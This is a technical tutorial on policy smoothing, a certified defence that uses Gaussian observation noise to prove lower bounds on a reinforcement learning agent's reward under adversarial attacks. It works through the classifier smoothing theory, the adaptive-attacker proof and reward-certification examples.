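# Policy smoothing: provable robustness for reinforcement learning agents

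## What is a certified defence, and how does random noise provide one for a classifier?

Policy smoothing protects a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) from an attacker who tampers with what the agent observes. The agent adds fresh random noise to every observation before choosing an action. This noise makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the reward the agent collects under any attack up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A certified defence is one that comes with such a proof. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adapts randomised smoothing, which others had developed shortly before to certify image classifiers. The mathematics is much easier for a classifier because it handles one picture at a time, and the guarantee for agents reuses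 most of that mathematics.

### An agent that plays Pong

In Atari Pong, a table tennis game, each side moves a paddle up and down and scores a point when the opponent misses the ball. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent to play it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In standard terms, the *state* is the complete internal condition of the game, which the agent cannot access. The agent instead receives an *observation*, made from pictures of the screen. One picture does not show which way the ball is moving, so each observation combines the last four, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, into a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

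The agent responds with an *action*, such as moving the paddle up, and receives a *reward*, which in Pong is the change in the score, +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. One game from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is its *total reward*, which in Pong lies between −21 and +21. Many papers discount later rewards, giving them slightly less weight. The *policy* is the rule, deterministic or random, that turns observations into actions.

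Mnih and colleagues derived their policy from an estimate of the Q-function, which assigns to each situation and action the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. The function is unknown, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. This deep Q-network, or DQN, has one output for each available action. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step, so they repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two sides. In Pong, the DQN averaged 20 points, compared with −20.4 for random play and −3 for an expert human after about two hours of practice. Better systems have followed, including a 2020 system that succeeded at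 57 Atari games, described in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). But the DQN has remained a convenient subject for experiments on robustness.

A network with one output per action only works if the actions form a short list. Such actions are *discrete*, and the games that Mnih and colleagues used offered between 4 and 18 of them. Actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle or a motor's torque, are *continuous*. A defence can guarantee that a discrete action stays exactly the same under attack, but a continuous action will usually shift at least slightly.

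### Attacks on observations, and the case for proofs

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed how fragile such agents are in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They altered only the pictures fed to a fully trained network, not the game itself. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the network less likely to choose its original action, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. In tests on four Atari games and three training algorithms, a shift of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's performance by half or more. No human could see a change that small, but storing the picture in the usual 8 bits per pixel would also erase it, so the attacker has to alter the numbers that enter the network directly.

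Cruder attacks also work. When Huang and colleagues allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best attack on one Pong frame painted a fake ball below the real one. The attacker does not need a copy of the victim's network. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations (the changes added to the picture) on a separately trained policy, and these still lowered the victim's score, though by less. In most games, this worked even when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm.

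Comparing attacks requires a measure of their size. Most work on smoothing uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. For example, a shift of 0.001 in all 28,224 numbers of a Pong observation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.168.

The natural fix is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the network during training and teaches it to withstand the attacks. This helps in practice, but a good test result shows only that the attacks in the test failed. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how earlier defences were proposed and then defeated. One group proposed distillation, and another broke it. Some argued that the slight movements of a real camera would spoil any attack, until others built attacks that survive rotation and scaling. *Obfuscated Gradients Give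 a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide which way to push each pixel. The harmful inputs still existed, and the paper developed techniques for finding them.

For a given input, a certified defence supplies a *certified radius* and a proof that no perturbation with a norm below that radius changes the output, so no new attack within the radius can succeed. Early methods obtained certificates by analysing the network itself, for instance by tracking every value that a perturbed input could produce at each layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods of this sort were then limited to networks with about 100,000 activations.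 Looser methods worked on larger networks, but not on any large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the inside of the network alone. Take any classifier f, the *base classifier*, and an input x. Make many copies of x, add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of every copy, and let f label them all. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the label that f gives most often. In symbols:

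g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here z is the noise vector, and the noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. The guarantee applies only to g, and the base classifier on its own stays as fragile as before.

Suppose an attacker replaces x with x + v, where v has ℓ2 norm ‖v‖. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + v form an identical cloud centred on x + v. The noise is much larger than the attack. For an input the size of a Pong observation and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a length of about 84. The two clouds differ only along the direction of v, where they are bell curves of standard deviation σ with centres ‖v‖ apart. If ‖v‖ is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the centres are a fifth of a standard deviation apart and the clouds share about 92% of their mass. The share of votes for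 any label can therefore change by at most 8 percentage points, even if f's output changes sharply between neighbouring pictures.

Three groups in quick succession bounded how far a label's share of the vote can fall, each more precisely than the last. Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy, a framework for computing on databases so that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of the output. Two parameters, ε and δ, limit the shift, so that an outcome with probability p can rise to at most e^ε p + δ. They treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise gives (ε, δ) protection against perturbations up to some size, no such perturbation changes the predicted label, provided that label's average score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. This gave the first certificates for a full-sized ImageNet network, though the radii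 were rather small. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii by comparing the noise distributions around the original and perturbed pictures using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

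Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of hypothesis testing. A statistician has one sample and must decide whether it came from distribution X or distribution Y, with at most a small probability of answering "Y" when the sample came from X. Under the lemma's rule, she answers "Y" at the points where Y is most likely relative to X, adding points in decreasing order of that ratio until the error probability reaches its limit. No other rule with the same error rate detects Y more often.

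Let X be the clean cloud and Y the shifted one, and suppose that f labels 90% of the clean cloud "stop sign". We don't know which 90%, so certification considers the worst f for the defender, whose "stop sign" region contains 90% of X and as little of Y as possible. By the lemma, we can build that region by adding points in increasing order of the ratio of Y's density to X's, until it contains 90% of X.

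For two round Gaussians of equal spread, the squared terms in the exponents cancel, and this ratio at a point u is exp(vᵀu/σ² + constant). It depends only on how far u lies in the direction of v, so the points with a low ratio form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. The most vulnerable of all possible classifiers, however complicated their decision boundaries, is therefore one with a single flat boundary perpendicular to v.

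A flat cut makes the rest easy. Write Φ(s) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. Let p_A be the share of the top label in the clean cloud and p_B the share of the runner-up. The boundary for the top label sits at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖v‖, so the top label keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ)

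of the vote. The same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ). The first number exceeds the second, and the prediction stands, whenever ‖v‖ is smaller than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. (The formula of Li and colleagues gives about 0.52 for the same inputs.) A perturbation of norm 0.3 could lower the top label's share of the vote from 90% to 75%, but it would take a norm of 0.64 to produce a tie. In an image the size of a Pong observation, a perturbation of norm 0.64 could change 100 pixels by 0.064 each, or all 28,224 by 0.0038, roughly one step of an 8-bit scale. The 0.001-per-pixel attack of Huang and colleagues has a norm of 0.168, so it would fall well inside the certified radius.

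The argument holds for any base classifier f, whether or not it is a neural network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R is tight: for every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its label. A particular network may still withstand perturbations longer than R, because real decision boundaries are seldom flat and perpendicular to the attack. Cohen and colleagues even construct a smoothed classifier that no perturbation can fool, although the formula gives it a radius arbitrarily close to zero. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still reports a notable gap in practice between the robustness that smoothing certifies and the robustness measured by attacks.

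Cohen and colleagues credit later work with another form of the theorem, which covers averaged scores as well as votes. Averaging any score between 0 and 1 over the noise and applying Φ⁻¹ to the average gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run 100 noisy copies of the input through f and note the most frequent label. Then they draw 100,000 new copies, count how often that label comes up, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which in their experiments holds with 99.9% probability. They use one minus this bound for p_B. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The second batch has to be new because the label may have been the most frequent in the first batch partly by chance, so its count there would tend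 to overestimate p_A.

If 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive the top label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example above falls from 0.64 to 0.63. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.55. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the bound too high, which the attacker cannot influence. Whenever the bound on p_A is right, the guarantee holds for every perturbation within the radius.

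The number of samples also limits the radius one can certify. Even if all n copies agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100 that is 0.933, which with σ = 0.5 gives a maximum radius of 0.75. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies that all agree. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier then abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker who cannot flip the label may still be able to push the vote towards a tie and force more abstentions.

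A label's share of the vote must be calculated over all the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider systems that discard some copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten, a label with 90% of the remaining votes may have only 9% of all the copies. Putting 0.9 into the formula can then certify a ball inside which the label changes. Khilji and colleagues found such cases with a released filter.

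### What a larger σ costs

For fixed vote shares, the radius is proportional to σ. But more noise also hides more of the picture, so f makes more mistakes and the gap between p_A and p_B narrows, which reduces the radius. Li and colleagues remark that the best σ is therefore not obvious. Ordinary networks are not trained on pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images from the start. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

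| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.00 costs 23 points of accuracy before any attacker has shown up.

According to Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, smoothing is still the most widely used probabilistic certificate. Diffusion models now remove much of the noise before f labels the picture, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster. The main alternative to smoothing limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and needs no sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled it to models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet.

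Kumar and colleagues chose smoothing for agents because it scales to inputs as large as a screen and needs no strict assumptions about the network. But the half-space argument requires both clouds to be round Gaussians of the same width, and an attacker who adapts to earlier events in the game can break that condition.

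## Why does the classifier guarantee fail for an agent, and what replaces it?

The first certificates for deep reinforcement learning adapted the classifier methods that analyse the network itself, without noise, and covered one step of an episode at a time. Kumar and colleagues used noise and certified the total reward of the whole episode. This required a new version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because an attacker who watches the agent can learn something about the noise it has drawn.

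### Certificates for one step at a time

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN to steer a simulated vehicle past a pedestrian by choosing among 11 headings. An attacker or a faulty sensor shifts the pedestrian's observed position. The agent receives only the shifted position and a limit on the size of the shift, which together define a region that must contain the true position. For each heading, the agent computes a lower bound on the network's Q-value over the whole region, and it takes the heading with the highest bound. A direct route gets a low bound if it would hit a pedestrian standing slightly to the left of the observed position, so the agent takes a wider path.

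Finding the exact minimum over the region is an NP-complete problem and too slow for a robot that has to act in real time. Lütjens and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. Each unit in their network outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Where a unit's input could be either positive or negative, they enclose this function between two straight lines. The bound for the whole network then becomes a linear formula, which is easy to minimise. In simulations with attacked or noisy observations, the agent collided less often as they enlarged the region it guarded against.

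However, the bound applies to the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Lütjens and colleagues assume that the network has learned the true Q-function. Even the true Q-function gives the expected future reward only for an agent that acts optimally from the next step onwards, which an agent still under attack may fail to do. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops the same kind of defence and adds a certificate of solution quality, but that certificate also depends on lower bounds on Q-values.

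Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, certified the action itself. For a given state, they compute an upper bound on how far any rival action's Q-value could rise above that of the agent's original choice, over every perturbation the attacker may use. If the bound is zero or less for every rival, the attacker cannot change the action. This is per-state action stability. (CROP, a later method, certifies single actions with the help of noise.)

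In a test on Pong, an attacker could change every pixel by 1/255 at every step. An ordinary DQN's score fell from 21 to −21. An agent trained to keep the computed bounds small still scored 21, and 100% of its actions could be certified. A second agent, trained against an approximate search for the worst perturbation, also scored 21 under attack, so the two look equally safe on test scores alone, but none of the second agent's actions could be certified.

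When every action in an episode has a certificate, the attack cannot change the total reward. The agent takes the same first action as it would without the attack, the game responds in the same way, and this repeats until the episode ends. Kumar and colleagues describe these earlier certificates as covering only attackers who do not adapt, which seems too harsh. If no allowed perturbation changes the action, it doesn't matter how the attacker chose the perturbation. A more serious limit is that Pong starts from a random position. Nobody can check every possible start, so the guarantee on the total reward covers only the tested starts.

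### How one uncertified action spoils the guarantee

If one action in the episode has no certificate, the attacker may be able to force a different action there, leading to states that the original episode never visited and for which nobody has computed certificates. Finding the worst possible total reward then requires playing out every action that the attack might cause. With n uncertified states and m possible actions at each, this takes mⁿ runs. (Zhang and colleagues print nᵐ, which looks like a slip.) Three possible actions at each of 20 states already require about 3.5 billion runs. Zhang and colleagues call the search "impractical for typical settings".

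They also proved a bound on the loss of reward that needs no search. It assumes an attacker whose perturbation depends only on the current state. Let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at any state and at any allowed perturbation of that state. (Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.) The attack then lowers the expected discounted reward by at most

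2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, at a single step. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. But the discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack could ever cost more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its D is either 0 or 1, and a single vulnerable state anywhere in the game makes it 1. The bound motivated a useful training method, but as a certificate it has the same all-or-nothing character as the certificates for single actions.

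For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues can only bound how far an attack shifts the action. Bounding the reward would also require knowing how the environment responds to slightly different actions, a problem they leave open.

### An attacker with one budget for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues allow the actions to change. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is travelling away from it, and a guarantee that insists on the same action at such moments wastes effort. The converse is that an attacker who can pick its moments will strike when the ball is about to arrive. Their attacker therefore has a single episode budget B, which it can divide among the steps as it likes:

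√(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + … + ‖v_T‖²) ≤ B,

where v_t is the perturbation at step t and T is the number of steps.

They call this threat model more general than a limit on each step, since the attacker also chooses the size of each perturbation. It does allow larger perturbations at a chosen moment, but an attacker who uses a full per-step budget b at all T steps has a total norm of b√T, which may be far larger than the total budget B. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, and after 1,000 such frames the total is 10.4. The worked examples below use a noise scale of 0.2, and their guarantee is already weak at a total of 0.6. So for an agent like Zhang and colleagues' Pong player, where every action has a certificate, the step-by-step method protects against much larger total perturbations. The episode guarantee has the advantage that it still holds when some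 of the actions change.

The attacker may know everything that has happened so far, including the states, observations, actions and noise vectors the agent has already drawn. This assumption is generous to the attacker, because a real one would have to infer the past noise from the agent's behaviour. The attacker may also make random choices. The agent need not observe the full state of the game.

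The attacker is still restricted in three ways. It can alter what the agent observes, but not the rules of the game or the actions the agent sends to the game. It must stay within its budget in every possible run, because an attacker that did so only on average could perturb less in some runs and more in the runs where a large perturbation does the most damage. And it must choose v_t before the agent draws the noise vector z_t. If the attacker could predict the output of the agent's random number generator, it could cancel the noise, and the theorem would no longer apply.

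Agents with a memory need one more convention. The Pong agent looks at the last four frames, so each frame affects several decisions. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs each frame once, when it arrives, and cannot edit it later in the agent's memory. The agent also adds noise to each frame once, and both changes stay with the frame for as long as the agent remembers it.

### How an agent leaks its noise

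If the attacker had to fix all its perturbations before the episode began, the classifier theorem would apply almost unchanged. The noise vectors of all the steps would form one long Gaussian vector, and the attack would shift its centre by a fixed vector of length at most B. The event "the agent reaches the target score" would take the place of the label, and the half-space argument would apply as before.

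The argument for the classifier guarantee fails when the attacker can react to what happens during the episode. Kumar and colleagues show this with a two-step example, to which numbers are added here. Suppose each observation is a single number and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. At the first step, the attacker adds 0.3 to the observation. The agent then adds its noise and moves up if the result is above a threshold, and down otherwise. By watching the move, the attacker learns whether the noise was high or low. It has √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 of its budget left, so at the second step it adds 0.4 if the agent moved up and subtracts 0.4 if the agent moved down.

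The *offset*, u_t = v_t + z_t, is the total change to an observation, attack plus noise. If we plot the first offset horizontally and the second vertically, the possible episodes without an attack form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. The attack moves this cloud 0.3 to the right, then splits it at the threshold. The right-hand part moves up by 0.4 and the left-hand part moves down by 0.4, producing a shape that no single shift of the original cloud could produce.

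The worst-case region is also no longer a half-space. For a classifier, it has one flat boundary, perpendicular to the attack. For an agent, the attack has a different direction in each part of the noise cloud, so the boundary slopes one way on the left and the other way on the right. In a game of several hundred steps, with thousands of pixels per observation, the region could be extremely complicated. One might reasonably worry that an attacker who strikes only when the noise is unlucky could do far more damage than the classifier formula allows.

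### Separating the game from the noise

Kumar and colleagues begin their proof by dividing the episode between two systems that exchange messages. System A contains the game and the agent's policy, and System B contains the attacker and the noise source. At each step, A sends B the current state, the observation and the previous action. B chooses a perturbation, draws the noise and returns their sum. A adds this sum to the observation, uses the policy to choose an action and advances the game.

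The benefit of this division is that A works in exactly the same way whether or not there is an attack. Given the same offsets, it produces the same messages with the same probabilities. Only the distribution of the offsets changes. When one compares the probability density of a complete episode with and without the attack, all the terms for the game and the policy therefore cancel, and the ratio is

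exp( Σ_t (2 v_t · u_t − ‖v_t‖²) / 2σ² ).

This is why the theorem makes no assumptions about the network or the rules of the game. The current state need not even contain everything relevant to the future (the Markov property). But if an attacker also altered the rules, system A would change and the terms would no longer cancel.

The guarantee applies to any event that is either true or false at the end of an episode, such as "the total reward was at least 10" or "the pole stayed up for 200 steps". Let p be the probability of this event when the agent plays with smoothing noise and nobody attacks. The task is to find how far an attacker with budget B can lower p.

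The first lemma shows that the attacker doesn't need randomness. Suppose that at some step the attacker tosses a coin to choose between two perturbations. The agent's chance of success is the average of its chances under the two. At least one perturbation leaves the agent with a chance no better than that average, so the attacker can always use that one. Repeating this for every step and every possible history gives an attacker with no randomness that does at least as much damage. It can still adapt its perturbations to what has happened, as freely as before.

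### Moving the whole budget to the first step

For a deterministic attacker, the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma already identifies the worst event for the agent, which is the set of episodes where the density ratio above is low. The probability of such a complicated region is hard to calculate. Kumar and colleagues' adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that one can straighten the region without changing its probability.

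In the two-step example, the value of the first offset determines the attacker's second perturbation, which is either 0.4 or −0.4. Where it is −0.4, we reflect that part of the picture from top to bottom, including the boundary of the worst-case region. The bell curve is symmetric, so the probabilities stay the same. Both parts of the cloud are now shifted up by 0.4 and form one round cloud centred at (0.3, 0.4), and the two parts of the boundary line up into a single straight line. The centre is 0.5 from the origin, which is the attacker's whole budget. A round cloud looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate the picture until the centre lies at (0.5, 0). The attacker now uses the whole budget at the first step.

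The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode. It assumes that the attacker spends any leftover budget at the last step by pushing further in the same direction, since this can only lower the worst-case probability. When the proof reaches step j, it has already collected the budget for all later steps into one vector at step j + 1, pointing along the first coordinate. Once everything up to the game's message at step j is fixed, the two remaining perturbations are constant, and the offsets at steps j and j + 1 together form a round Gaussian cloud. The distance of its centre from the origin equals the budget that remained before step j. Rotating the cloud moves all of this budget to step j and leaves none at step j + 1, without changing the probability of the worst-case region either with or without the attack. Repeating this for each earlier step puts the whole budget B in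 the first coordinate of the first perturbation.

In Pong, the resulting attack would change one pixel of the first frame by B and then do nothing for the rest of the game. It would be a terrible attack against a real Pong agent, but it is useful for calculating the guarantee. For any agent, game and attack, the agent's probability of success is at least the probability of the worst possible event under this simple attack.

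### The guarantee

With the budget all in one coordinate, the worst-case region is a half-space again. It contains the episodes where the first coordinate of the first offset is below σΦ⁻¹(p), since this gives it probability p without an attack. The attack moves the centre of the bell curve towards the boundary by B. This proves Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues:

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

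This lower bound uses the formula for a label's share of the vote in a smoothed classifier, but replaces the perturbation of one picture with the budget for the whole episode. A matching upper bound, which has a plus sign in front of B/σ, limits how far an attack could raise the probability of an event. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success for σ = 0.2.

| Success without attack | B = 0.2 | B = 0.4 | B = 0.6 |
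|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

For example, when p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. A budget of 0.2 is one standard deviation of the noise, so it lowers this to 1.33, which gives a guarantee of Φ(1.33), or about 0.91. At B = 0.6, the guarantee for an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of clean episodes is more than twice as high as for one that succeeds in 99%. This is because, in the worst case that the theorem considers, the more reliable agent keeps its successful episodes further from the boundary.

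The formula does not include the number of steps or pixels, but an attack of constant strength still uses more of the budget as the episode gets longer. For example, the attack of Huang and colleagues shifts every pixel by 0.001, which has a norm of 0.084 on one new frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Over 100 frames the total norm is 0.84, and an agent with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2 then has a guaranteed success rate of only 3%.

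Zhang and colleagues' certificate for a fully certified episode shows that a particular run keeps its reward, whereas Theorem 1 bounds a probability over many runs. An agent with a guarantee of 0.91 may still fail in any given episode. But the guarantee holds even if an attack changes some of the agent's actions, and it allows continuous actions and doesn't require analysing the agent's network.

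### A shorter proof

In an appendix to their 2026 work on discarded votes, Khilji and colleagues prove the same inequality in a way that makes it clearer why adapting does not help the attacker. The method comes from research on differential privacy and can be applied to observations.

Assume first that the attacker always spends its budget exactly, so that the squared norms of its perturbations add up to B² in every run. The density ratio then depends on the episode only through the single number

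S = v₁ · u₁ + v₂ · u₂ + … + v_T · u_T.

In a clean episode, the offsets are pure noise, and v_t is the perturbation that the attacker would have chosen at that point. Given the history, v_t · z_t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²‖v_t‖². Its moment generating function is therefore exp(λ²σ²‖v_t‖²/2), for any number λ. Applying this at one step after another gives

E[exp(λS − λ²σ²(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_T‖²)/2)] = 1.

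The sum in the brackets is always B², so we can take it outside the expectation. This leaves E[exp(λS)] = exp(λ²σ²B²/2), which is the moment generating function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²B². So S has exactly this distribution, however the attacker adapts. The attacker's reactions change how much variance each step contributes, but not the total.

Under attack, every offset also includes v_t, which adds ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_T‖² = B² to S. S still follows a bell curve with standard deviation σB, but its centre moves by B². This is a shift of B²/(σB) = B/σ standard deviations, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the formula of Theorem 1.

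An attacker might also leave some of its budget unused, for example by stopping when the noise has already caused the harm it wanted. S would then no longer be exactly Gaussian. Khilji and colleagues deal with this by adding one more Gaussian variable after the episode ends, where it cannot affect the outcome, and using the remaining budget on it, so the total used is always exactly B². Any event in the original episode is also an event in this enlarged experiment, so the same bound holds for both.

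The argument holds wherever the Gaussian noise enters the agent. Khilji and colleagues apply it to controllers that add noise to proposed actions, with an attacker who shifts the centre of that noise. On a simulated navigation task with hazards, where runs ended at the goal or after 500 steps, one of their controllers avoided all safety penalties in 211 of 256 clean runs. Allowing for sampling error, they put its success rate at 0.694 or higher. With σ at about 0.195, the formula then guarantees a success rate of at least one half for every attack with a total norm of up to 0.099. The theorem applies to whatever event one chooses, and avoiding penalties is easier than reaching the goal. Only 78 of the 211 successful runs reached the goal, and the rest ran out of time.

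### What it means for the bound to be tight

Khilji and colleagues' proof gives the same bound as Theorem 1, and no proof that uses only p, B and σ could give a better one. Kumar and colleagues show this with a game that lasts a single step. The agent takes the winning action if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and the losing action otherwise. Without an attack, the agent wins with probability p. An attacker who adds B to the first coordinate lowers this to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

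In a one-step game the attacker has nothing to react to, so over all possible games and policies, the worst case is the same for an adaptive attacker as for one who fixes the perturbations in advance. Adapting can still help a great deal in a particular game. Suppose a game has two steps, and a coin toss at the start decides which one counts. At that step, the agent uses the cut-off rule from the one-step game, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.4. An attacker who must commit before the toss can divide the budget or put it all on one step, but cannot reduce the agent's success rate below about 0.81. An attacker who sees the result first can put the whole budget on the step that counts, which reduces the success rate to 0.63. That is the value in the table, and no attack with this budget can go lower against any agent with the same p and σ.

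As with the classifier radius, a tight bound may still lie far below a given agent's true robustness. In the one-step game, a small push in a single direction decides the whole outcome, but in most games the agent can recover from a bad move. In a full game of Pong, for example, a perturbation during one rally has little effect on the next, but the worst-case game behind the theorem lets it affect all later rewards. Kumar and colleagues obtained no useful certificate for the full game. The formula depends on the game only through p, so for a given p it gives the same bound whether mistakes fade or the first one is fatal. A better bound for Pong would have to use some property of Pong, such as the weak link between rallies.

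## How is a reward guarantee computed, and how strong was it in the first experiments?

Theorem 1 bounds how far an attack can lower the probability of a single event, such as a total reward of at least 100. Kumar and colleagues also bound the agent's average total reward by applying the theorem to every total the agent could reach and combining the results.

### From clean episodes to a guarantee

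The calculation has five steps:

1. Train the agent with Gaussian noise of scale σ on its observations.
2. Let the trained agent play m episodes with fresh noise of the same scale and no attacker, and record each total reward. Kumar and colleagues used m = 10,000.
3. For every possible total x, find the share of episodes that reached at least x, and subtract a margin for sampling error. This gives a lower bound p(x) on the true probability.
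4. Replace p(x) with Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − B/σ), the lowest value to which an attacker with episode budget B could push it.
5. Add up these reduced probabilities over all x to get a lower bound on the expected total reward.

The bound is valid however the agent was trained, but an agent trained without noisy observations tends to play badly in step 2, which leaves little reward to certify.

No attacker is involved at any stage. The clean episodes measure how well the agent performs under noise, and the theorem converts this measurement into a guarantee against attacks. The budget B is used only in step 4, so one set of episodes is enough to compute the guarantee for every budget.

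An agent needs only one certificate for the whole game, whereas a smoothed classifier needs a separate one for each picture. Each episode begins from a random starting position, so the 10,000 episodes already average over the game's starts. Once the certificate is ready, the agent runs at almost its normal speed, because each step requires only one noise vector and one pass through the network. The guarantee assumes that the agent will later face the same game, so the measured probabilities no longer apply if the starts become harder than those in the test.

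### How probabilities add up to an average

Suppose that an agent's total reward is always 0, 100 or 200. In episodes with noise but no attack, it earns the first 100 points with probability 0.99 and the second 100 with probability 0.9, so its mean reward is 99 + 90 = 189.

If the attacker's budget equals the noise scale, then B/σ = 1. Theorem 1 then lowers 0.99 to Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 0.91, and 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 0.61. The mean reward under any attack with this budget is therefore at least 91 + 61 = 152.

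In general, let a be the lowest possible total reward, let s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n be a list of thresholds, and let p_j be a lower bound on the clean probability of reaching s_j. Then the expected reward under attack is at least

a + (s₁ − a) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − B/σ) + Σ_{j ≥ 2} (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − B/σ).

With fewer thresholds, the bound is lower but still valid. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses the m observed rewards as the thresholds.

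The formula comes from work on classifiers. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers two bounds for certifying a network's confidence in a label, which is a number between 0 and 1, and not just the label. The simpler bound uses only the average confidence over the noisy copies, so it has to allow for the worst case with that average, in which the confidence is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The second bound uses the whole distribution of confidence values, which rules out that worst case if most of the values lie between those extremes. For example, if a network gives a label a confidence of 0.55 on every noisy copy, no attack can change the average, but the simpler bound still allows it to fall quickly.

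The table applies both bounds to the agent above. The last row also allows for the sampling error of 10,000 episodes.

| Certified mean reward | B/σ = 0 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the mean alone | 189 | 145 | 69 | 16 |
| From the full distribution | 189 | 152 | 86 | 29 |
| From 10,000 episodes | 186 | 142 | 71 | 19 |

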